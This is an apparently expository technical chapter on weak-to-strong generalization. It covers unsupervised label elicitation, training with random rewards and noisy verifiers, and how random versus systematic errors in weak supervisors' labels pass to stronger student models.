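The search typically begins with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped only moderately.

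The table compares accuracy before training, after finetuning on ICM's labels, and after finetuning on outside labels. The model was Llama 3 8B for the mathematics task and 70B for the other two.

| Task | Zero-shot | ICM labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
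| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

On TruthfulQA, a student that learned nothing from a supervisor scoring 60 percent and used this method instead would have a PGR of 0.97. A zero-shot baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would also score about 60 percent.

In one of their tests, five human annotators had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. They labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8 percent accuracy, which is close to guessing. Finetuning on ICM's labels gave 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.5 for correct labels, so the model could clearly do the task. A prompt containing the human labels failed to bring out its full ability because they were too inaccurate and too few. If the annotators' errors were random, the label-count formula for near-chance supervisors implies that about 173 of their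 labels are worth one correct label, so all 48 together are worth less than one.

The student needs outside labels when it can't guess what the supervisor wants. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but told the model only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. Labels can also help on ordinary tasks. When the researchers trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of responses, human labels worked better on average than ICM. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent.

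Without outside labels, a method may also pick up the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this by adding distracting features to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods when the distraction was sycophancy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when it was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense. The paper's hypothesis is that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, whether or not it is the truth. A few outside labels might then help by indicating the right concept, even if they are too noisy to teach it.

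*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over possible sets of answers and shows that choosing the most coherent set is equivalent to choosing the one with the shortest description under that prior. The paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because the prior came from an enormous amount of human text. The methods are "unsupervised" only in the sense that nobody supplied labels for the task itself.

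Finetuning on weak labels can similarly draw out knowledge the model already has. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a large model's internal representation, using correct labels, and averaged 72 percent accuracy on a subset of their language tasks. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the classifiers, accuracy rose to 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for full finetuning on correct labels. Finetuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the representation, even though some of those labels were wrong. Repeating the experiment with random labels in the finetuning step would show how much of this gain requires a supervisor.

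### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

The most extreme test of prior knowledge is to train a model on a signal that contains no information. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program called the verifier rewards the correct attempts. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with worse and worse substitutes for the verifier. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

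| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Judged by the gain alone, random rewards would look nearly as good as a perfect supervisor. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 90 percent. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, so a better prompt could have produced much of the gain from random rewards.

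Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour a useful habit because the training algorithm, GRPO, clips its updates, which biases training towards outputs the model was already likely to produce. Clipping limits how far one step can change the probability of an output. Without it, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average, because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

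Later work has disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. The gains mostly did not appear in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, where some models got worse. They were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. Every substitute reward changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of them before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards, but random or incorrect rewards produced at most small and unstable gains.

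*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in capability.

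The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent after 500 steps. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Since neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics, training must have strengthened something that the instruction alone already evoked.

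For weak-to-strong experiments, it matters little whether the model drew on a reasoning habit it already had or on answers it had already memorised. In both cases its accuracy improved a great deal, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were right.

### How accurate a noisy reward must be

A verifier that is sometimes wrong is closer to a weak supervisor than a coin toss is. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises its quality as

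$$
J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},
$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers that it accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The paper's theory predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as $J$ is above zero, and that the outcome changes at $J=0$. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary.

On a balanced two-class task with equal error rates in both classes, a supervisor with error rate $h$ has a $J$ of $(1-h)-h$, or $1-2h$. The same quantity determines how many labels with random errors a student needs. A supervisor with 55 percent accuracy has a $J$ of 0.1.

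Moderate noise does little damage in practice. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while corrupting some of the rewards. Average performance stayed within 1 point of the clean-reward result at noise rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. Their confidence intervals allow larger losses, and they caution that an overall error rate doesn't fully describe the learning signal. These verifiers were still far better than chance, so the results provide little evidence about a $J$ close to zero.

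Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct for the noise instead. If the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho_0$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho_1$ of correct ones, the adjusted reward

$$
\tilde r = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}
$$

averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The denominator is $J$, so as the verifier approaches chance the adjustment magnifies every random error. With a $J$ of 0.1, it multiplies them by ten. Cai and colleagues found that a second correction, which needs only the rate of wrong rejections, was more stable under heavy noise.

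### What carries over from rewards to labels

Weak-to-strong experiments need the same controls, because if random rewards can improve a model, an improvement after training on poor labels may not have come from the labels. The condition that the signal must be better than chance also applies, at least for random errors. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a strong prior can override the predictions based on $J$, and this should also apply to a student that was good at the task before training.

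Gains from random rewards in reinforcement learning are no reason to expect similar gains from training on random labels. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens answers that the model itself produced, and the updates from random rewards cancel out on average, apart from effects such as clipping. Training on coin-toss labels, by contrast, pulls every confident prediction towards 0.5, including the correct ones, because the labels average 0.5 and the ordinary loss is smallest when the student's prediction equals the average label. Accuracy may not fall at first, because a prediction that shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6 still favours the same class, but longer training can also make the student fit the noise.

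Wrong rewards also differ from wrong labels. Shao and colleagues chose wrong answers that the model gave often, and they suggest that many were close to the truth, so rewarding them still rewarded mostly sound reasoning. But in a two-class task, the wrong label is the opposite of the right one. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) flipped the labels of the examples in its prompts, which reduced performance more than leaving the examples out in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. The average loss in performance was 0.432 with flipped labels and 0.223 without examples.

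Accuracy isn't comparable between the two settings either. If a model solves only 10 percent of its problems, a verifier that rejects everything is 90 percent accurate, but its $J$ is zero and it gives the model nothing to learn from. A verifier that accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones is only 60 percent accurate, but its $J$ is 0.2. Finally, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise for each group of attempts, whereas a supervisor's label for a given example stays the same every time the student sees it, so extra passes through the data can't average out the supervisor's errors.

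### Baselines for a near-chance experiment

An experiment with a near-chance supervisor needs at least three baselines, all using the same student. The first is the student's zero-shot performance, which should be measured with a carefully chosen prompt. The second trains the student on random labels, for as many steps as it trains on the supervisor's real labels. The simplest way to make random labels is to shuffle the supervisor's own labels among the examples, which keeps the class proportions and confidence levels but breaks the link with the inputs. The third trains the student without any supplied labels, using ICM, the student's own majority votes or a similar method.

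Suppose such an experiment gives the following results.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52% |
| Student, zero-shot | 70% |
| Student trained on shuffled weak labels | 66% |
| Student trained without outside labels | 78% |
| Student trained on the weak labels | 80% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% |

The student gained 28 points over its supervisor, with a PGR of 74 percent. It finished 14 points above the student trained on shuffled labels, so it used information in the weak labels. But it would have reached 78 percent without any supervisor, so the supervisor added only 2 points. That contribution would have looked like 10 points without the no-label baseline, and like 14 with the shuffled-label baseline alone, partly because the shuffled labels made the student worse.

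Flipping the labels, as in the peptide experiment, is a poor check when the supervisor is near chance. If the supervisor is 52 percent accurate, the flipped labels are still 48 percent accurate, so training on either set may give similar results. Shuffling the labels is most informative when the experiment uses the confidence loss, which gave three quarters of the weight to the student's own predictions for the largest students in Burns and colleagues' experiments. If the student does just as well with shuffled labels, it is learning from its own predictions rather than from the supervisor.

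## Random and systematic errors, and which ones a student copies

The number of mistakes in the weak labels is a poor guide to how many the student will copy. Mistakes that the student can't predict from the input tend to cancel out over many examples, but it can learn mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern as if they were part of the task.

### What makes an error systematic

A supervisor's error is systematic for a student if the student can predict it from the input, and random if it can't. More precisely, suppose we sort the inputs into all the kinds that a student with a given pretraining, training method and number of labels can tell apart. The supervisor's errors are random for that student if the error rate is the same on every kind, and systematic to the extent that the rate varies between kinds.

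The same errors can be random for one student and systematic for another. Suppose a supervisor mislabels every review longer than 500 words. A student whose features include length could learn this rule, but the errors would be random for a student that cannot represent length.

A student doesn't necessarily copy an error that it could predict. As with near-chance supervisors, it learns the wrong answer only for kinds of input that the supervisor gets wrong more than half the time. The table shows the effect for a supervisor that makes 200 errors on 1,000 examples of a two-class task. It assumes that the student can recognise the group containing the errors, has enough labels to learn the most common label for each kind of input, and would make no errors if its labels were correct.

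| Where the 200 errors are | Supervisor's error rate there | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all 1,000 examples | 20% | 100% |
| In a group of 500 | 40% | 100% |
| In a group of 250 | 80% | 75% |
| In a group of 200 | 100% | 80% |

The supervisor is 80 percent accurate in every row. When its errors make up 40 percent of a group, the student corrects them all, even though they are systematic. When they make up 80 percent, the student copies all 200 and makes 50 more, because it repeats the supervisor's usual mistake on examples that the supervisor got right.

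### Label noise, variance and bias

A supervisor's mistakes can come from label noise, variance or bias. Label noise is an accident in producing a single label, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button, and would probably disappear if the annotator labelled the example again. A variance error comes from the particular training examples and random seed used to train the supervisor, and would probably change if researchers retrained it on a fresh sample of the same size. A bias error would persist however often they retrained the supervisor, perhaps because the model is too small to represent the task.

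For squared error, *Discrepancies are Virtue* gives the standard definitions. Write $f$ for the trained supervisor's prediction on an input, $f^*$ for the truth and $\bar f$ for the average prediction over many retrained supervisors. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f^*)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(\bar f - f^*)^2}_{\text{bias}}.
$$

If the truth is 10 and three retrained supervisors predict 11, 13 and 15, their average is 13. The squared bias is 9 and the variance is about 2.7, which add up to the average squared error of about 11.7. Errors in class labels don't split as neatly, but roughly, a supervisor's mistake is a bias error if most retrained supervisors would also get that example wrong, and a variance error if most would get it right.

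Variance errors depend on chance, so a different training run would put them elsewhere, but the student normally learns from only one trained supervisor. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that no outside process corrupts the labels when one model labels data for another. The supervisor gives the same input the same label every time, unless someone samples its answers at random, so its variance errors are a fixed function of the input, just as its bias errors are. The student can learn that function if its features can express it.

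The same happens to noise in the supervisor's own training data. If an annotator mislabels a few examples by accident and the supervisor fits them, the supervisor will make related mistakes on new inputs, so the student's training labels will contain a fixed pattern of errors instead of random noise.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

The SciQ comparison of hidden features with random flips is the cleanest test of whether the kind of error matters. Each supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the features. It trained on 10,000 examples and produced hard labels for another 13,000. The student was the same kind of classifier, but Burns and colleagues gave it every feature, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly.

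The students barely improved on these supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was below 100 percent, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights. The random flips were as common as the classifiers' errors but followed no pattern in the student's features, and they led to much larger gains.

A third version combined both kinds of error. The researchers took the supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random. The student recovered to roughly the accuracy of the supervisor before the flips, and no higher. It removed the added noise but kept the errors from the missing features.

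This makes a large gain ambiguous. Suppose the supervisor is 85 percent accurate and the researchers flip 20 percent of its labels. The full set of labels is then 71 percent accurate (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2). A student that reaches 85 percent accuracy has gained 14 points over its labels without correcting any of the original supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then compared six sets of labels on full language-task datasets. One set came from an ordinary weak supervisor. They made the other five by flipping correct labels until each set's error rate matched the weak supervisor's.

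| Labels | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those for the longest inputs |
| Shortest prompt | Those for the shortest inputs |
| Ceiling model unconfident | Those where the strong model trained on correct labels is least sure |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those where that model is right and most sure |

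PGR varied widely across the six, although accuracy was identical within each dataset. During training, students with an ordinary weak supervisor often improved for a while and then began to copy its mistakes. They copied errors on the longest inputs much faster, since length is an easy feature to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

The initial improvement explains why the stopping point matters so much on these tasks. Using correct labels to choose it gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than using weak labels. Students can therefore learn the ordinary weak supervisor's errors, but they tend to learn the task first.

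None of the five artificial patterns realistically models human error. Burns and colleagues note that it is trivial to find errors that students recover from well, such as random noise, and that we learn little from them about supervision by people. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy leaves out something important about a supervisor than evidence of how any real supervisor would perform.

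### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also made the weak labels as easy as possible to copy. They gave every prompt an extra sentence in which someone says they think the answer is correct or incorrect, always matching the weak label, and asks what the model thinks. The supervisor and its mistakes were unchanged, but the student could now read the weak label from the prompt instead of having to predict it.

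| Training loss | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With the ordinary loss, the students learned to repeat the labels they were shown and gained almost nothing over the supervisor. The confidence loss did little better on average, but the results differed widely between tasks, and students still improved noticeably on several. On the original tasks, the confidence loss had reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly by making students copy fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

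The test is extreme in that the added sentence was also present when the researchers tested the student, so the student could read off the supervisor's answer to each new question. Without the sentence, it would have to predict that answer from the question alone. The worry behind the experiment is that a superhuman model that knows people very well might be able to do this. If so, a human supervisor's errors would be more systematic for the student than those of an equally accurate small model.

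### When fitting a mistake causes other errors

A student with a good representation may be unable to fit a supervisor's mistakes without getting other examples wrong. Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition for weak-to-strong generalization. Their argument uses neighbours, inputs that mean nearly the same thing, such as a film review and a paraphrase of it. A student is robust if it usually gives neighbours the same answer.

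Suppose the supervisor labels a review correctly and its paraphrase incorrectly. A robust student can't match both labels. If most mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, copying the mistakes would also make the student contradict many correct labels, so it fits the weak labels better by ignoring the mistakes.

The theorem measures this with an expansion coefficient $c$. Within one class, take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student could answer correctly and robustly, and find all their neighbours among the mislabelled examples. If the set makes up 50 percent of the correctly labelled examples and $c$ is 0.8, those neighbours must make up more than 40 percent of the mislabelled ones. Write $\alpha$ for the supervisor's error rate in the class, which must be below one half, $D$ for how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, and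 $R$ for the share of inputs on which it isn't robust. If $D$ and $R$ are small enough, then

$$
\text{student error} \;\le\; D + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,R.
$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $c = 0.8$ and a fully robust student, the limit on the student's error rate is $D - 0.04$. A student that disagrees with 15 percent of the weak labels is therefore wrong on at most 11 percent of examples, compared with 20 percent for the supervisor. Since an error rate can't be negative, a fully robust student must disagree with at least 4 percent of the weak labels, however much it trains.

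Lang and colleagues tested the idea on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible" and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. It gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors.

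| Reviews that the rule labels | Measured expansion $c$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. Among the reviews the rule had left unlabelled, it was wrong on only 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones. It had therefore learned something about sentiment beyond the words "incredible" and "horrible". A student that only counted words could have matched every label by putting all its weight on those two.

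The theory predicts this difference between the two classes, but the evidence comes from one dataset with an unusually simple supervisor. The measured values of $c$ may also be too high, because computing the true value requires finding the worst set of examples among a vast number, and the researchers used a randomised search that can miss it.

### Variance in shared and separate features

Lang and colleagues' condition doesn't depend on whether the mistakes come from variance or bias. *Discrepancies are Virtue* deals with variance specifically, using linear regression on features that stay fixed after pretraining. The supervisor trains on $n$ labels containing random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student trains on $N$ weak labels. The supervisor's relevant features span $d_w$ directions and the student's span $d_s$. Write $d_o$ for the overlap between them. When the supervisor's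 features are Gaussian, the student's variance is

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d_o + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_o)\right).
$$

In the directions the two models share, the student inherits the supervisor's variance, and adding more weak labels does not remove it. In the supervisor's remaining directions, the variance shrinks by a factor of $d_s/N$.

In the paper's simulations, the supervisor had 200 directions and the student had 100. With 10,000 weak labels and an overlap of 10, the expression in brackets is 10 + 0.01 × 190, or about 12. With an overlap of 90, it is about 91. The supervisor's figure is 200 if $n$ is much larger than $d_w$, so the student keeps about 6 percent of the supervisor's variance when the overlap is 10 and about 46 percent when it is 90.

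The paper illustrates this with two models that identify the make of a car. The supervisor relies on the shape of the body and the student on the logo. If the supervisor learns from a few badly labelled photographs, what it learns about body shapes will be slightly wrong. It will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same photograph, but its mistakes will have almost nothing to do with logos. The student therefore can't predict them from logos, and they average out as if they were random.

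In the simulations with a small overlap, the student beat both its supervisor and the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's $n$ labels, provided that $n$ was moderate and $N$ was large. With a large overlap, it beat only the supervisor. When the label noise was so low that variance no longer dominated, the student could fail to beat even its supervisor.

In an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs, the student stayed the same while the supervisor varied. The student used features from CLIP ViT-B/32, a network trained on images and captions, and the supervisors used five sizes of the ResNet image network. PGR tended to be higher when a smaller share of the supervisor's feature directions overlapped with the student's. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors that are less like them.

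Adding random noise to the ages in the training data also raised PGR, probably because the noise gave the supervisor extra errors of a kind the student could remove, much as the random flips did on SciQ. The higher PGR doesn't mean that noisier data produced better students.

The theory assumes that both models have features good enough for the task, so that bias is small compared with the noise. It also relies on earlier evidence that finetuning behaves approximately like linear regression on fixed features. Either assumption may fail when the supervisor is weak because it doesn't understand the task.

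### Supervisors dominated by variance or by bias

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both variance and bias. Each model has a set of random features and learns only how to weight them. Ridge regression penalizes large weights. If the penalty is too small, the supervisor fits the noise in its training data and its error is mostly variance. If the penalty is too large or the supervisor has too few features, its error is mostly bias.

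Each model's error falls as $n$, the number of correct labels used to train the supervisor, grows. If the supervisor has the best possible size and penalty, no student trained only on the supervisor's labels can improve at a faster rate than the supervisor does. The student can't recover information that the supervisor failed to extract from the correct labels, so it can only gain an advantage if the supervisor used those labels badly.

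When a supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student with a suitable size and penalty can always improve on it by dropping the noisier minor directions of the supervisor's solution. The supervisor's error may not fall at all as the number of correct labels, $n$, grows, while the student's falls at the best rate any method could achieve. In one case covered by the theorem, with very many features and at least as many weak labels as correct ones, the student's error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. Giving the supervisor 1,000 times as many correct labels would then leave its own error about the same but reduce the student's by a factor of 100.

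When bias dominates the supervisor's error, a faster rate is possible only under narrower conditions. The student must have more features than the supervisor, and the task must be smooth enough for the models to learn it efficiently. The improvement can occur even if the supervisor's training labels contain no noise, but it disappears if both models have practically unlimited features or if the student has unlimited weak labels.

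With unlimited weak labels, the student can improve the rate only by reducing variance, which requires it to have fewer features than its supervisor. This is odd for a strong student, and it suggests that the theorem describes the benefit of a better-regularized second model more than that of a more capable one. The results also concern only rates, so a student could still have half its supervisor's error at every $n$ even if both errors shrank at the same rate.

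In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance for students trained on Amazon product reviews. GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised two larger Qwen models. Bias was much larger than variance, and enlarging the student mainly reduced bias. They contrast this with the variance-dominated case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*.

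Their measurements are of the trained students, so they don't show how much variance the supervisors had. If a student filtered out its supervisor's variance, its remaining error would also be mostly bias. But some of the supervisors' variance did reach the students. Xu and colleagues trained several supervisors on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower loss than students of a single supervisor, mainly because their variance was lower.

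Their theory explains why averaging should help. A student will outperform its supervisor on average if its predictions equal the mean prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced it. For squared error, the gain then equals the supervisor's variance around this mean. Averaging several supervisors approximates the mean but does not remove the bias they share, so if they all misread sarcasm, the average will too.

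### The part of the error that reaches the student

Li and Cai put these cases into a single formula. A student can learn only certain functions of the input, those that its features can express. Split the supervisor's squared error into the part that lies within those functions, $E_{\text{in}}$, and the part that lies outside them, $E_{\text{out}}$. Let $A$ be the error that the student would have with correct labels. In the simplest case, where the student finds the best fit to the weak labels on unlimited data, the errors are

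$$
\text{supervisor} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student} = A + E_{\text{in}}.
$$

The student inherits $E_{\text{in}}$ in full and none of $E_{\text{out}}$. It beats its supervisor if $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $A$.

Their example of supervisors with an average squared error of 5, whose students have an error of 3 or 6, follows from this formula. It arises, for example, when $A = 2$ and the supervisor's error is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A student that can represent only the direction with the smaller error inherits 1 and has an error of 3, while a student that can represent only the direction with the larger error inherits 4 and has an error of 6. The supervisors in the two cases are equally accurate, and their separate errors are the same size.

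A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice. Suppose two supervisors train the same student, with $A = 2$. The first has $E_{\text{in}} = 4$ and $E_{\text{out}} = 1$, and the second has $E_{\text{in}} = 1$ and $E_{\text{out}} = 8$. The supervisors' errors are 5 and 9, but the resulting students' errors are 6 and 3. Li and Cai prove that, if the student's features leave enough room on both sides of the split, knowing $A$ and the supervisor's error only narrows the student's error to the range from $A$ to $A$ plus the supervisor's error. For the first supervisor, that range is 2 to 7.

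The formula also predicts the failure on SciQ. A student that has all of its supervisor's features can represent everything the supervisor predicts. The only part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent is therefore the part of the truth that neither model can represent, so $E_{\text{out}}$ equals $A$ and the gain is exactly zero. The match is only approximate, because the SciQ students used logistic regression and hard labels, which the proof doesn't cover.

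The proof requires a linear learner, meaning that a student trained on the average of two sets of labels must predict the average of what it would predict after training on each set separately. This holds for a linear layer on top of a frozen model when training minimises squared error, with or without a ridge penalty. It also holds for gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after a preset number of steps. It does not hold for full finetuning of a language model, or even for a linear student if researchers choose its stopping point or penalty separately for each supervisor.

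Accuracy alone can't rank supervisors, and showing this doesn't require linearity. The SciQ classifiers and the random flips had the same accuracy but produced very different students, and so did the six sets of labels on the language tasks. Li and Cai's result adds that more detailed measurements of the supervisors' errors, including how those errors overlap, wouldn't be enough either, because the ranking depends on the student.

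Unlabelled data can't determine the ranking. Li and Cai construct two possible truths and a pair of supervisors whose predictions and students are the same whichever truth holds. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. Any method that decides without correct labels whether this student beats its supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths. Comparing supervisors shows where they differ but not the errors they share.

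A few correct labels can supply the missing information. Researchers choosing among $m$ supervisors need to resolve at most $m-1$ independent differences between the candidate students, however many features the student has. With two supervisors, they need to make only one comparison, and the number of correct labels it takes depends on how noisy those labels are and how far apart the two students' predictions are.

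## How the mix of errors changes as supervisors get stronger

Intuitively, weak supervisors should make random errors and stronger ones systematic errors. A model that has learned almost nothing has to guess, while a better one has learned heuristics that fail on particular kinds of input. If this were true, students could at least filter out the errors of near-chance supervisors.

Suppose two supervisors have to choose the better of two answers to each question, and both are right 52 percent of the time. The first knows which answer is better for 4 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of its guesses right. The second always picks the longer answer, which is the better one 52 percent of the time.

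The first supervisor can teach a student well. If the answers it knows are spread evenly across all kinds of question, its errors are random for any student. By the formula for random errors, the student then needs 625 times as many labels as it would if all were correct, but with enough of them it can approach its ceiling. If the known answers all concern one topic, the labels on every other topic are random guesses, and the student has to generalize from that topic. The second supervisor mainly teaches the length rule. A student that trains on its labels for long enough will also pick the longer answer and score 52 percent, and more labels only make the rule easier to learn.

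Low accuracy therefore doesn't imply random errors. We have to measure whether weaker supervisors make more random errors, and the answer depends partly on how we measure it.

### Ways to measure the mix

The most direct way to measure the mix of errors is to retrain the supervisor several times with new random seeds or new training data, then separate the errors that most runs share (bias) from those that most runs avoid (variance).

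This majority rule works badly when the supervisor's accuracy is near chance. If researchers train 11 versions of the guessing supervisor, a majority will share about 62 percent of any one version's errors by luck alone. Counting an error as shared only when at least 10 of the 11 versions make it reduces this to about 1 percent. If all 11 versions of the other supervisor learned the length rule, they would make exactly the same errors. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't show what a student can learn, since a student may copy the variance errors of the one supervisor it learns from.

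A variant that takes less compute is to ask one trained model the same question many times. This measures only the randomness in sampling answers. An error specific to that training run looks like bias, because the model repeats it every time.

Researchers can also check whether different models make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. On questions with two possible answers, two models that are each 80 percent accurate and err independently are both right on 64 percent of examples and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 84 percent, the excess is 16 points out of a possible 32, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. A score of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues extend this measure to multiple-choice questions,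 where two models can be wrong in different ways, and use the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

This comparison misses rules that only one model follows. A supervisor that picks the longer answer and another that picks the first answer could have a similarity of zero, even though both follow a rule perfectly. The comparison can also overstate how much of the error comes from the models, because two models that both give the correct answer appear to share a mistake when the answer key is wrong.

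A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the supervisor's errors from the input. This comes closest to testing what a student could learn, but errors can be the wrong thing to predict. The second supervisor's length rule fails whenever the shorter answer is better. A probe that can measure length but can't judge the answers will find an error rate of about 48 percent whichever answer is longer, so the errors will look random. Training the probe to predict the supervisor's labels instead solves this problem. The same probe would predict all of the second supervisor's labels, while no probe could be expected to predict more than about 52 percent of the first one's. Even then, a probe's failure is weak evidence that there is no pattern, because a student with better features or more data might find one.

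### Mistakes that different models share

The broadest evidence for the claim comes from comparing models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that different language models' wrong answers are systematically correlated, closely enough to sort the models into families.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by HuggingFace and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

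| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company and, on HuggingFace, for shared architecture and similar size. Their regression for Helm implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure is about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52 percent for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. The trend is much flatter on HuggingFace, where the corresponding figures are about 40, 45 and 39 percent.

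These results support the claim that stronger models make more similar mistakes, but they contradict the claim that weak models' mistakes are random. Even the less accurate pairs agreed far more often than they would have if they had picked wrong answers at random. However, the results come from general-purpose models, few of which are likely to be as inaccurate as a near-chance supervisor.

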